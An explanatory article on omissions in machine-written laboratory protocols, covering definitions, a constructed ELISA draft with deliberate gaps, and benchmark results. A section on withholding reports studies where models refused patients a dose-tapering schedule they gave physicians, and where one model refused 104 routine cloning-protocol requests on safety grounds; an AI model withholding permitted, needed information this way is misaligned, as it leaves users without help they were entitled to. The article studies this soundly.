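# Errors of Omission in Machine-Generated Lab Protocols

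## What it means for a protocol to leave something out

A laboratory protocol is a set of written instructions for carrying out an experiment. It lists the materials, the steps in order, and the conditions each step depends on, such as temperature or duration. Scientists write protocols for one another in journals, kit manuals and shared lab folders. Large language models now write them too, and some laboratories turn the resulting text into commands for robots. A protocol can mislead by stating something false, but it can also fail because it omits something that the person or machine at the bench needed. Such omissions are hard to define because no protocol includes every detail.

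### What a protocol contains

Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho (2018), in *A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences*, list 17 elements that a protocol should report. They examined 530 published and unpublished protocols and the author instructions of nine journals, then consulted working biologists on a draft. Several elements identify the document (title, author, version, licence, origin). Others help a reader judge whether the method suits the job, by giving its purpose, applications, advantages and limits. Most of the rest cover materials, from the organism and equipment to recipes for solutions. The procedure is set out in numbered steps, with critical steps, pause points, timing and troubleshooting.

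The guideline covers individual conditions. An incubation, in which samples sit while a reaction takes place, needs a time, a temperature and a type of incubator. A wash needs a solution, a volume and a number of repeats. Giraldo and colleagues consider even "room temperature" too loose and give it a range of 15 to 25 °C, taken from pharmacopoeias. The biologists they consulted also described experiments that went wrong because a protocol left out disposable items. For example, samples contaminated one another when a protocol did not mention filtered pipette tips. None of the nine journals' instructions covered such items.

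A protocol could satisfy all 17 elements of the inventory and still leave out waste disposal and controls. The inventory includes cautions for toxic or corrosive chemicals, but not how to dispose of waste. Controls, which it also omits, are the comparison samples that show whether a result comes from the thing under test or from something else.

### How people and programs review a machine-written protocol

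A machine-written protocol usually passes an automatic check and then human approval before it reaches the bench. *BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic cell-culture system in which language models retrieve a published method, turn it into a structured plan and write the protocol from the plan. A rule-based program then checks the coverage and order of the steps, the branches and the consistency of the numbers, and a person must approve the text before any laboratory use. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts a "protocol firewall" at the same point, in which a language model looks for defects, proposes minimal repairs and tests them for up to 12 rounds. Ambiguities that the available evidence cannot settle go to a human.

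The human role varies widely between systems. *PRISM* (2026) notes that two earlier systems for automated chemistry relied on people to verify a procedure before it ran. In *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), validation errors go straight back to the laboratory agent's model for correction, but the user must explicitly approve every operation that would change something. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a person gives approval once, by clicking on a panel that shows the wells the agent may use, the objective, the injection budget and the method. The agent then runs its experiments without asking again, while software checks each submission against the approved limits.

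An approver can see a wrong well or an excessive budget in that panel and object to it, but has to think of anything missing without a prompt. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers can do this.

### Omission and commission

A protocol has an *error of omission* when it leaves out something that its *executor*, the person or robot carrying it out, needs to achieve its purpose. An *error of commission* is something incorrect in the protocol, such as a wrong reagent or an impossible temperature.

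Li and colleagues built a test set that contains both kinds of error. They damaged sound protocols, each in one known way, with 500 protocols for each of four kinds of damage. Changing an incubation from 37 °C to 4 °C is an error of commission. Deleting the step that stops a labelling reaction, just before the cells are washed, is an omission. The other two kinds are harder to classify. If one step prepares a certain number of samples and a later step uses reagents for a different number, at least one of the figures is wrong, so this is an error of commission, although a reader may be unable to tell which figure to correct. Li and colleagues call it ambiguity when "500 µL of PBS" (a common salt buffer) becomes "an appropriate amount of buffer", but by the definition above it is an omission, because the sentence no longer gives the amount or identity of the buffer.

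*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) makes a similar distinction for machine-written answers to questions about scholarly papers. It separates omitted from incorrect content and uses the code "lacking details" for answers that contain the general concept but not the procedural or parameter information.

An omission also has no line of its own, so a reviewer who works line by line has nothing to mark as wrong. *BioPRM* (2026) describes a checker that receives a whole protocol and one target step and must label that step correct or erroneous. Its error types are a wrong action, object, parameter or state. A deleted step can't be selected as the target, so the checker can detect the deletion only through a later step whose precondition, the state it relies on, no longer holds.

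### Missing by what standard?

Few protocols include an instruction to open a tube before pipetting from it, and nobody counts the omission as an error. Calling something missing means comparing the protocol with something else, the *completeness standard*. There are three candidates for this standard.

A reference text is the easiest standard to apply. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) scores model output against a source protocol. Omitting required content that the source supports lowers recall, the share of the expected content that appears in the output. Adding content that the source doesn't support lowers precision, the share of the output that the source supports. Two assessors with the same source should reach much the same verdict, but that verdict will reflect every peculiarity of the source. For instance, *Development of a Miniaturized,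 Automated, and Cost-Effective Device for Enzyme-Linked Immunosorbent Assay* describes treating the reaction chamber with two different blocking solutions in succession, where other published methods for the same kind of test use one. A draft that copied this method but left out the second solution would be scored as incomplete, even though it might work perfectly well.

*Dont ignore omissions!* (Reiter, February 2026) discusses machine-generated text in general and argues for judging omissions by the text's purpose, which for a protocol means the experiment's goal. Reiter defines an omission as important information left out of the text. In translation, one can assume that everything in the source belongs in the output. But he points out that most generated text summarises its input, so an evaluator has to work out which content the text needs to fulfil its purpose and check only for that.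 Leaving out the rest is not an error, and including it may make the text less useful. Deciding what is needed requires knowledge of the subject. Reiter also discusses testing for omissions against a gold-standard list of required content, in which case whoever writes the list needs that knowledge.

Reiter also claims that omissions are harder to detect than hallucinations, which are content a model has invented. His account of method suggests this is because an evaluator can find hallucinations by splitting the text into claims and checking each one, but the text does not list what is missing. There is less agreement on how to check for omissions. He suspects this has influenced research. His search of the papers from ACL 2025, a large conference on language technology, found 96 that mentioned hallucination and none that mentioned omission. However, his claim about difficulty concerns health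 applications, and he bases it on experience without measuring it. A reviewer who has run the same assay two hundred times may know the required items from memory, so the difference in difficulty could be small for that person.

The result of Reiter's test depends on how broadly one defines a protocol's purpose. If the purpose is only to obtain a correct number, waste disposal instructions are optional. Under the definition of omission used here, the purpose also includes obtaining that number without hurting anyone.

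The third standard is the executor's knowledge, since an instruction that is complete for one executor can be incomplete for another. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) translated kit manuals into commands for a laboratory robot. The instruction "Wash 4×" became 34 device commands, including which pipette channels to use and where to move the plate. A trained person doesn't need any of that written down. Qiu and colleagues' system expanded "Medium is changed every other day" into separate operations for removing the old liquid, adding the new and returning the dish to the incubator, but it left the volume field empty because the source gave no volume. A technician who feeds cells every week would probably add the usual amount without noticing that the number was missing.

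A single line can meet one of the three standards and fail another. *Flow-Based CL-SMIA for the Quantification of Protein Biomarkers from Nasal Secretions* describes a plate test that includes blocking the plate with a casein solution for one hour. The paper gives no temperature for this step, although it specifies room temperature for several others. Suppose a model copies the line faithfully.

- Against the reference text, nothing is missing.
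- Against the goal, something probably is. Bio-Rad's *ELISA Plates* gives one hour at 37 °C as the usual blocking condition, while the swab-testing study *Development of an ELISA for Evaluation of Swab Recovery Efficiencies* used one hour at room temperature for most of its variants and an hour and a half at 37 °C for two of them. The right time and the right temperature depend on each other and on the reagents.
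- Against the executor's knowledge, the answer depends on the executor. A colleague from the same laboratory would use room temperature and be right. A new student might guess, and a robot would need a number.

A statement that a model "omitted 12% of the required content" means little unless we know who decided what the protocol had to include, and for which users.

### A draft with one wrong reagent and five gaps

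The enzyme-linked immunosorbent assay (ELISA), a routine test that measures a protein with antibodies, illustrates the differences. According to StatPearls' *Enzyme-Linked Immunosorbent Assay (ELISA)* (2026), one component of the reaction sticks to a solid surface. In the common "sandwich" form, that component is a capture antibody on the bottom of a small plastic well. It holds the protein of interest, and a second antibody carrying an enzyme attaches on top. The enzyme then turns a colourless chemical, its substrate, into a coloured one. More protein gives more colour, which an instrument measures as absorbance.

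The draft below is constructed for illustration. No model produced it, and its target is ovalbumin, the main protein of egg white.

*Measuring ovalbumin in a food extract by sandwich ELISA (constructed draft)*

1. Dilute the capture antibody in PBS as its data sheet directs. Add 100 µL to each well of a 96-well plate, seal the plate and leave it overnight at 4 °C.
2. Empty the wells and wash them three times with 300 µL of wash buffer (PBS with 0.05% Tween 20, a mild detergent).
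3. Add 100 µL of food extract, or of ovalbumin standard at one of seven known concentrations, to each well. Run everything in duplicate. Seal the plate and incubate for 2 hours at 22 °C.
4. Wash three times as in step 2.
5. Add 100 µL of detection antibody linked to horseradish peroxidase (HRP), diluted as its data sheet directs. Seal the plate and incubate for 1 hour.
6. Wash five times as in step 2, then tap the plate upside down on absorbent paper.
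7. Add 100 µL of pNPP substrate solution and incubate for 30 minutes at 22 °C.
8. Add 100 µL of stop solution (0.16 M sulfuric acid).
9. Measure absorbance at 450 nm within 30 minutes and read the ovalbumin concentrations off the standard curve.

The wrong reagent is the pNPP in step 7, which is a substrate for alkaline phosphatase. HRP needs TMB instead. The sandwich protocol from the reagent maker Thermo Fisher pairs HRP with TMB and a reading at 450 nm, and alkaline phosphatase with pNPP, sodium hydroxide as the stop solution and a reading at 405 nm. The table in R&D Systems' *Sandwich ELISA (Colorimetric)* gives the same pairings. A reviewer can see the wrong word in the draft, near an acid stop and a 450 nm reading that both contradict it. If nobody corrects it, HRP leaves the pNPP unchanged, the plate stays clear, and the reading can't reveal any of the draft's other faults.

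If someone adds TMB to step 7, five things are still missing. By a stricter standard, there would be more. Giraldo and colleagues, for example, would want catalogue numbers. The most useful difference among the five is when each omission becomes apparent.

| Missing from the draft | Where it belongs | When it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A blocking step | Between steps 2 and 3 | The run fails |
| The incubation temperature | Step 5 | The run fails, if the executor guesses badly |
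| Blank wells | Step 3 | The result is misread |
| Disposal of the acid stop solution | After step 9 | The result looks fine, but someone else is exposed to a hazard |
| A warning against letting the wells dry out | Between steps 6 and 7 | The run fails only sometimes |

**The run fails.** The capture antibody does not cover all the plastic, and the bare patches can bind other proteins, including the enzyme-linked detection antibody. A blocking step fills those patches with an unrelated protein such as casein. Without it, colour develops where there is no ovalbumin. Biocompare's *ELISA Troubleshooting* lists inadequate blocking first among the causes of high background. The executor loses a plate and a day but learns that something is wrong.

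The missing temperature in step 5 is less certain to do damage. An executor who looks at steps 3 and 7 will probably choose 22 °C and get a normal plate, but one used to a 37 °C incubator may not. The instrument maker Berthold lists an incorrect incubation temperature among the causes of high background.

**The result is misread.** A blank well receives every reagent but no sample, so its colour is all background, which the executor subtracts from the other readings. The swab-testing study also included control wells that lacked one antibody or the other. The draft has only standards and extracts. The executor will still get a reading for every extract, but may mistake background for egg protein in part of that reading. Without blanks, the missing blocking step is also harder to diagnose, because the excess colour would be most obvious in those wells.

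**The result looks fine, but someone else is exposed.** After step 9, a full plate holds almost 10 mL of stop solution mixed with the substrate, and the protocol doesn't say how to dispose of it. The acid is dilute at the 0.16 M that Thermo Fisher supplies, but R&D Systems' table gives 2 M for the same purpose, about twelve times as concentrated. A laboratory that swaps one product for the other still has no disposal instructions. The executor has a good standard curve and no reason to reread the protocol. More successful runs won't reveal the omission, and whoever empties the bin or cleans the sink may come into contact with the acid.

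**The run fails only sometimes.** After the last wash in step 6 the wells are nearly empty, and they must not dry out before the substrate goes in. The kit maker Cygnus Technologies warns that drying compromises the enzyme's activity. How fast a plate dries depends on the room and how people handle it. IDEXX, another kit maker, tells users to keep the assay away from bright windows and air-conditioner drafts, and Enzo cautions that too much tapping can dry the plate and give inconsistent results. The draft includes tapping but doesn't specify when to stop. Someone who has the substrate ready before the final wash may never see the problem, while a colleague who stops to answer the phone gets weak or patchy colour from the same instructions. The first person may not think of preparing the substrate early as part of the method. That habit is an example of tacit knowledge, which practitioners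 use without having written it down.

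## How often protocols leave things out, and why models do it

The gaps in the ovalbumin draft are deliberate, but published methods have gaps too. Language models learn from those methods, so the fair comparison is between a machine-written protocol and what scientists write down.

### What published methods leave out

*Reproducibility2020* (Freedman, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey by the journal *Nature* in which nearly half of researchers felt that incomplete protocol descriptions in published articles hindered efforts to reproduce methods. The survey recorded opinions, so it doesn't show what share of protocols is incomplete. *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* (Cobey, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a newer survey, in which 1,630 biomedical researchers rated 17 possible causes of irreproducible results. It doesn't update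 the *Nature* figure because incomplete descriptions of methods were not on the list.

*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact cancer papers published between 2010 and 2012. For each experiment, the team read the paper and its supplementary files, tried to write a complete protocol, and noted how much they would have to ask the original authors. All 193 experiments needed clarification. The team rated the need as "few" clarifications for 17 experiments, "some" for 77, "moderate" for 60, "strong" for 29 and "extreme" for 10.

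The ratings cover very different gaps. One experiment in the mildest group lacked catalogue numbers, the cell density at one step and some instrument settings. One in the worst group lacked the number of cells injected into each mouse, the injection volume and the exact days on which the original team took measurements. When asked, the authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of experiments, and gave no help or no reply for 32%. In reply to one request for specific details, they said that "a standard procedure was used".

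The standard behind the zero out of 193 result was strict, so the result makes the problem look worse than it is. A competent laboratory could run many of these experiments by filling the gaps with its own practices, and the replicators sometimes did. One paper on prostate tumours in mice gave no detailed protocol for producing the tumours, so they used the replicating laboratory's usual approach. The laboratory can follow the completed protocol, but nobody can tell whether it matches the original. The papers are also old, and Freedman and colleagues describe later reforms, such as the publisher Cell Press removing its length limits on methods sections, so recent papers might have fewer omissions.

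Even with the authors' answers and a round of peer review, 51 of the 76 experiments that were started needed changes to the protocol. Some of these protocols may still have been missing a key part. But Errington and colleagues also consider that the original procedure may never have worked as described, or that the replicators may have departed from it without noticing, so the 51 cannot all be counted as omissions.

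### Scores that inherit the reference's gaps

Errington and colleagues found the gaps by trying to turn each paper into a working protocol, which is slow. Developers of protocol-writing models want a score that a computer can calculate thousands of times. O'Donoghue and colleagues made an early attempt at this in 2023 with BioPlanner, which, according to *K-Bench* (2026), automates the evaluation of protocol planning.

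Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used such a score as a training signal in *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism*. They collected more than 23,000 protocols from Nature Protocols, Bio-protocol and protocols.io, and built the SciRecipe dataset from the roughly 12,000 that remained after cleaning. They trained a model, Thoth, on this dataset to answer requests in four parts: its reasoning, a machine-readable list of steps, the same steps in ordinary prose, and a safety note. Each step on the list has one action, the objects it acts on, and parameters such as temperature or concentration.

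Their metric, SCORE, compares this list with a reference protocol's list. An answer scores zero if it lacks one of the four parts or if its prose doesn't match its list. Otherwise, SCORE multiplies a score for the number of steps by a score for their order and content.

The score for the number of steps is cos(πd/2M), where d is the difference between the answer's step count and the reference's, and M is 60% of the reference's step count, rounded down. Against a ten-step reference, an answer that drops one step scores 0.97, one that drops three scores 0.71, and one that drops six scores zero. The score doesn't depend on which steps are missing, and an answer with one extra step also scores 0.97. Answers also lose credit if their steps are too long on average.

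An answer gets full credit for order if its actions follow the reference's sequence, even if some are missing. Sun and colleagues chose this rule because laboratories do skip or repeat steps, whereas a shuffled protocol is invalid. Deleting the blocking step from an ELISA therefore does not lower the order score. The content score compares objects and parameters only between steps that have a counterpart in the other list, so it leaves out the deleted step. The deletion mainly lowers the step count, and it may slightly reduce the credit for later steps because they have moved up one place.

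The table applies SCORE's rule for parameters to a single incubation step, assuming that the objects match. It shows what happens when the reference has a gap.

| Step in the reference | Step in the answer | Credit for parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Incubate the plate for 1 hour at 22 °C | Incubate the plate for 1 hour at 22 °C | 1 |
| Incubate the plate for 1 hour at 22 °C | Incubate the plate | 0 |
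| Incubate the plate | Incubate the plate | 1 |
| Incubate the plate | Incubate the plate for 1 hour at 22 °C | 0 |

When the reference gives no time or temperature, SCORE gives full credit to an answer that also omits them and none to one that supplies them. SCORE is also the training reward, so Thoth would have earned more for copying such a gap than for filling it. This may have happened rarely, since SciRecipe's sources specialise in methods, and Freedman and colleagues consider that methods journals usually give enough detail, unlike most other papers. SCORE also requires a safety note, but its formulas don't compare the note's contents with anything, so a note that omits acid waste would lose no credit.

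Better formulas could fix some of this, for example by weighting a blocking step more heavily than a second label on a tube. But a formula that only compares the two texts cannot detect an item missing from both.

### What graders found in model-written plans

A rubric lists the points a good answer should cover, and it can include points that no source text mentions. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built the rubrics in *BenchBench-Protocol* from changes that scientists had made to published protocols during their own work. At least two reviewers with doctorates and bench experience checked each of the 149 tasks. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%.

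The 41% of rubric points that Claude Opus 5 lost combines omissions and errors, so it doesn't show how much of what the scientists needed was left out. The benchmark's developers also chose difficult tasks and did not measure how well human experts would do. Experts checked the rubrics, but a language model did the grading.

OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes a broader set of life-science tasks that experts wrote and reviewed, with an expert-written rubric for each. Protocol design falls under one of the benchmark's seven workflows. The benchmark's main result is again a rubric score, which alone can't distinguish missing content from wrong content.

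The most specific evidence about missing content comes from molecular cloning, the routine assembly of pieces of DNA into small rings called plasmids. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 65 tasks. In 50 tasks, the system received a list of available materials and had to write a protocol for making a specified plasmid, and a simulator then ran the protocol. In the other 15, the system had to work out which DNA constructs an experiment needed. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 30.6% overall.

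Most failures on those 15 design tasks were incomplete designs. One task involved an experiment that uses light-producing enzymes to measure how often cells read past a stop signal in a gene. The experiment needed five constructs. Of the 39 designs the systems submitted, 38 had four constructs correct, but all 39 lacked the fifth, a control that distinguishes reading past the stop signal from starting again after it. In another task, two related constructs each contained a hidden sequence that bacteria treat as a start signal, and the experiment required removing it from both. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol fixed the first construct in every attempt, but no system fixed the second.

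The systems sometimes did too much rather than too little. One task asked for the smallest set of constructs that would settle a question. Most systems submitted four constructs and passed, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol submitted eight in every attempt and failed.

Omissions are harder to identify in the results for the 50 protocol-writing tasks. Some protocols joined a piece of DNA into an opened plasmid without first removing the phosphate groups from the plasmid's ends, a step that keeps the plasmid from closing up empty. Others included the right steps but relied on the false assumption that the piece could go in only one way round. Only the first error is an omission, but both can leave a mixture in the tube. The published breakdown groups failures by the first problem that stopped the simulator and has no category for missing steps. Of GPT-6 Astra's 500 attempts, 135 passed, 246 failed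 first on the design of primers (short pieces of DNA that mark the stretch to copy), and 92 ended with something other than a single product. A protocol that failed on its primers may also have had other gaps further down.

These benchmarks show that models leave out things that matter, but they don't give a rate for missing steps, conditions, controls or waste instructions. For medicine, *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) cites a study by Wu and colleagues that tested 31 language models on 100 specialist-consultation cases and classed 76.6% of the clinical errors as omissions. The share may differ for laboratory protocols, where an answer usually contains many more numbers to get wrong.

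Graders could find the missing control because they had a reference design. Sivakumar and colleagues observe that a failed cloning plan typically looks complete and well reasoned, and that only someone who already knows what the experiment requires can see the mistakes.

### Gaps in the source texts

A model might leave out a detail because its sources lack it, because the request didn't describe the setting, or because the model has the detail and withholds it. A single protocol could have all three kinds of gap, and each needs a different remedy.

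One explanation is that models learn omissions from their sources. Errington and colleagues found that none of 193 experiments came with a full method, so a model that learned from such papers has seen many protocols without cell densities, catalogue numbers or injection volumes. Citation habits make this worse. Freedman and colleagues point out that researchers may report following a method "as previously described" when they changed it. Even papers on new techniques omit detail, they add, because they build on established techniques that no paper describes in full. A model can therefore read the whole chain of citations and still not find the number. The empty volume field in the robotic cell-culture system's protocol is a small example of a gap carried over directly from the source.

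That system at least left the field visibly blank. A model writing fluent prose can pass on the same gap without marking it, or fill it with a typical value, which may turn the omission into an error of commission.

But this explanation fits some omissions much better than others. It predicts that models will leave out the same things as papers do, which are mostly small particulars. The cloning failures look different, because removing phosphate groups from a plasmid's ends is an ordinary precaution, and Sivakumar and colleagues attribute few of the failures to a lack of basic knowledge. In the light-producing experiment, several systems mentioned in their answers that cells might start again beyond the stop signal, but they treated this as background that would be the same in every construct and left out the control that would have measured it. Fuller papers might not have helped, since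 the relevant idea was already in the answers.

The evidence shows that published methods and generated protocols both leave things out, but it doesn't show that the omissions in published methods cause those in generated protocols. To test that, researchers would need to give a model full and trimmed versions of the same methods and compare the protocols it wrote.

### Gaps in the request

Whether a missing step is an error sometimes depends on facts that only the user has. A sandwich ELISA protocol without a blocking step is correct if the user's plates arrive coated and blocked, but a user with bare plates who follows it will lose a day. If the request doesn't mention the plates, the model can cover both cases, ask, or guess. If it guesses, the protocol may be complete only for a setup the user doesn't have.

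This explanation is possible because the protocol and cloning benchmarks both give the model a fixed request and don't let it ask the scientist questions. According to both papers, ordinary use is different because scientists explain their limits on reagents, instruments and time as they go. *BenchBench-Protocol* suggests that models might do better if they could ask clarifying questions, but neither benchmark tested this, so it remains a reasonable guess.

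In the cloning tasks, systems often failed even when the request was detailed. Each protocol-writing task came with an inventory of starting materials and notes on their properties, which is far more than most people type into a chat window, yet the best system still failed 73% of the time. In 11 of the 50 tasks, the main difficulty was chemical marks on the DNA, which can stop a cutting enzyme from working. Some of those tasks didn't specify which bacterial strain had produced the plasmid, so it was unclear whether the plasmid carried the marks. An experienced biologist can write a sound protocol without knowing the strain, either by putting the plasmid through a strain that leaves the DNA unmarked or by choosing a cutting site that the marks don't affect. Some systems ignored the problem, and their protocols left the plasmid uncut. Naming the strain in the request would have hidden their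 failure to plan for this uncertainty without fixing it.

Vague requests probably explain a larger share of the missing conditions than of the missing controls. A temperature or volume often depends on the lab's equipment, but the research question, which the user has already stated, usually determines which controls are needed.

### Details the model has but withholds

A model may also omit a detail that it is able to supply. Results from repeated attempts hint at this. When *BenchBench-Protocol* scored each model on the best of its ten answers to a task, Claude Opus 5 recovered 39.5% of the credit it had missed on average. Some of the gain may come from choices the model got right by chance, but some may come from details that one answer omits and another includes. Chance variation would explain such omissions without any policy of withholding.

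To test whether a model is withholding information, researchers have to keep the facts the same and change who asks. Gringras did this with 60 medical scenarios in which the clinically correct answer conflicts with the cautious response that safety training tends to produce. He collected 3,600 responses from six models. Each response received one score for the harm in what it got wrong and another for the harm in what it left out, on a scale from 0 (a workable path for the user) to 4 (total refusal).

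In 22 of the scenarios, the models received the same case from a patient and from a physician. In one, a patient whose psychiatrist had retired was running out of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all ten attempts, but gave a physician asking about the same case a substantive plan in all ten. Across the five models that allowed a fair comparison, the score for omission harm was 0.38 points higher for patients than for physicians. For the required actions most likely to trigger a safety refusal, the share that the models supplied was 13.1 percentage points lower for patients. The share of other required actions did not differ.

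In the same comparison, Llama 4 gave poor answers to both patients and physicians, which suggests that it lacked the knowledge. A filter removed a third of GPT-5.2's answers to physicians after the model had written them, and Gringras left the model out of the comparison. A patient might be unable to tell missing knowledge, filtering and deliberate refusal apart.

Gringras's findings have limits even within medicine. The two versions of each question differed in tone, pronouns and question type as well as in the asker's profession. A lawyer, or a layperson who showed some competence, got answers closer to the physician's, so the job title itself did not trigger the withholding. Claude Opus 4.6 did the main scoring, including of its own answers, although it followed a physician's written procedure and two physicians checked a sample of 100. Gringras also built the scenarios to provoke a conflict,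 so they can't show how often withholding happens in ordinary use.

The medical result is only an analogy for laboratory protocols, but it shows that a model can leave out a detail it knows. A similar test would be easy to run by requesting the same routine protocol as a student and as a laboratory head, then comparing the steps. But withholding probably doesn't explain most of the gaps in the ovalbumin draft. A blocking step and a blank well pose no hazard that would trigger a refusal, and safety training should make a model more likely to mention acid disposal.

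On the cloning benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon refused 104 of its 500 protocol-writing attempts on safety grounds, while the other seven systems refused none. Nearly all of those refusals left the user with no protocol, which can't be mistaken for a finished one. But a user could send a protocol with an undisclosed missing control to a reviewer without noticing the omission.

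## Missing steps and missing conditions

How easily a reviewer can find a gap depends partly on what is missing. The ovalbumin draft lacks a blocking step and, in step 5, an incubation temperature. Omitting the blocking step undermines later steps, but none of them requires the temperature from step 5. A list of omissions would largely obscure this difference.

### What each step needs and what it leaves behind

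Every step has preconditions, the states that must hold before it can work, and effects, the states it leaves behind. Pipetting buffer from a tube into a well, for example, requires an open tube containing buffer, and leaves less buffer in the tube and more in the well. In a sound protocol, each precondition is either an effect of an earlier step or something the executor has from the start. Deleting a step removes its effects, so any later step that relied on them has an unmet precondition, even though its wording hasn't changed.

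The table traces this through the ovalbumin draft, with the washes left out for brevity.

| Step | What it needs | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coat the wells | Bare plastic | Capture antibody on most of the plastic |
| Block the wells (missing) | Coated wells with bare patches | No bare patches |
| 3. Add the food extract | Capture antibody, no bare patches | Ovalbumin held by the capture antibody |
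| 5. Add the detection antibody | Ovalbumin in place, no bare patches | Enzyme only where there is ovalbumin |
| 7. Add the substrate | Enzyme only where there is ovalbumin | Colour that tracks the amount of ovalbumin |

Steps 3 and 5 both need a surface without bare patches, and no step in the draft produces one. The wash in step 6 can't make up for this, because it removes only loose antibody. The executor has followed every instruction correctly, and the plate still shows colour where there is no ovalbumin.

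The missing blocking step is hard to notice from the draft because no other step mentions a blocked surface. Only a reader who already knows that antibodies stick to bare plastic can tell that step 5 depends on blocking. If step 1 had been deleted instead, the protocol would begin with an instruction to empty wells that had not been filled, and a careful reader who knew nothing about ELISA might notice the problem.

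Software that records dependencies has the same problem. LabCompiler, built by Li and colleagues, converts a protocol into a graph in which each operation lists the earlier operations it depends on. The list can include only operations in the graph. A graph of the ovalbumin draft could link step 5 to the coating and the washes and look complete. LabCompiler therefore has to find deleted steps before it draws the graph, which is one job of its protocol firewall.

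The missing temperature doesn't break such a chain. A plate always has some temperature, so the incubation in step 5 still takes place and some detection antibody binds. Step 6 therefore has the antibody-bound plate it needs, and every later step also has the right kind of input. But the temperature affects how much antibody binds in an hour, so omitting it may spoil the measurement. A reviewer who follows the states from step to step won't find this gap, but would find it by comparing step 5 with steps 3 and 7, which both give 22 °C.

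### Two thousand protocols with one error each

Li and colleagues tested whether language models can find and repair both kinds of gap. Experts selected source protocols from the SciRecipe dataset, and the team generated about 4,000 altered versions, each with a single intended error. Automatic checks reduced these to 2,400, of which 2,000 formed the test. Five reviewers with doctorates and laboratory experience examined a fifth of the test protocols to confirm that the error was real and the reference correction was sound. Each deleted step had to produce a state that a later step used.

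Each model under test received an altered protocol, named the kind of error, and returned a corrected version without seeing any suggested corrections. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro then scored each correction from 0 to 2. Gemini-3.1-Pro was also one of the models under test, so it scored some of its own corrections. A correction received 2 points if it was complete and consistent with the reference, 1 if it had a minor omission or inaccuracy, and 0 if it left the defect in place or introduced a serious new error. The team averaged the two scores and rescaled them to 100. Experts rescored 30% of the answers, and on average their scores were within two points of the models'.

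The table gives the results for the seven models that worked from a direct prompt, without LabCompiler's additional checks.

| Error in the protocol | Correctly named, range | Repair score, range | Claude Opus 5, named | Claude Opus 5, repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted step | 65–80% | 26–39 | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| Vague instruction | 27–48% | 15–27 | 47.4% | 25.3 |
| Replaced parameter or reagent | 45–79% | 29–61 | 79.4% | 61.2 |
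| Inconsistency between steps | 38–54% | 40–56 | 54.4% | 56.2 |

Six of the seven models named deleted steps correctly more often than any other kind of error. The exception, Claude Opus 5, named replacements more often, but by only one percentage point. These results conflict with the claim that reviewers catch wrong content and miss absent content, and with the evidence from language models that judge clinical notes. However, all seven models were worst at naming vague instructions, which are also omissions by the definition used here, though Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as badly on inconsistencies. MiniMax-M3 named 27% of the vague instructions correctly, hardly better than the 25% expected from picking one of the four kinds at random.

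The high score for deleted steps may partly reflect how the test works. Every protocol contained exactly one error, so models didn't have to detect whether an error was present. A model that defaulted to "missing step" when it couldn't identify the error would do well on deletions and badly on the other three kinds, which is roughly the pattern for the weaker models. The published results don't show which wrong answers the models gave, so the size of this effect is unknown. A model can also name the right kind of error based on the wrong step.

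The appendices don't describe any sound protocols in either of the team's test sets, and they don't report a false-alarm rate, the share of sound protocols that a reviewer wrongly flags. The test therefore doesn't show how often one of these models would wrongly report a missing step in a sound protocol.

### Noticing a gap without being able to fill it

Claude Opus 5 named deletions and replacements about equally often, but its repair score was 38.9 for deletions and 61.2 for replacements. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a smaller gap, scoring 39.0 and 52.6. This suggests that these models often recognise that a step is missing but can't supply it.

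Part of the difference arises because restoring a deleted step takes more work than correcting a changed value. A model can correct an incubation temperature changed from 37 °C to 4 °C by replacing one number, and the wrong number shows where the error is. To restore a deleted step, it must work out where the step belongs, what the executor does and for how long, and which reagent to use and how much of it. A mistake in any of these could lose the model a point. The scores also don't show how the failures were distributed. Claude Opus 5's 38.9 is an average of about 0.8 points out of 2, which it could have reached by repairing four protocols in ten completely, or nearly eight in ten with a minor fault in each.

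Models that are better at repairing replacements aren't necessarily much better at repairing deletions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 37.3 on deletions and 35.0 on replacements. Claude Opus 5 scored 26 points higher than DeepSeek on replacements but less than two points higher on deletions. No directly prompted model scored above 39 on deletions. If deletions were harder only because restoring a whole step takes more work than correcting a single number, a stronger model should have improved more on them.

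Repeated checking helps with some errors much more than others. Li and colleagues ran LabCompiler's firewall with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 400 of the protocols, once with a single round of diagnosis and repair and once with the full loop of up to 12 rounds. The full loop raised the repair score by 9.1 points for replacements and 10.4 for inconsistencies between steps, but by only 1.7 for deleted steps and 3.3 for vague instructions. This is probably because rereading a protocol can reveal that two statements conflict or that a number doesn't suit the operation, whereas a deleted step may leave no trace in the text.

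Worked examples, by contrast, improved detection more than repair. A second version of LabCompiler had a memory of lessons from 400 other damaged protocols and their corrections. It identified 93.8% of deletions, up from 80.0%, and 64.2% of vague instructions, up from 49.6%. Both gains were about twice as large as those for the other two kinds of error. Repair scores for deletions and vague instructions rose by only about five points, to 44.4 and 35.3, which is less than half of the available credit.

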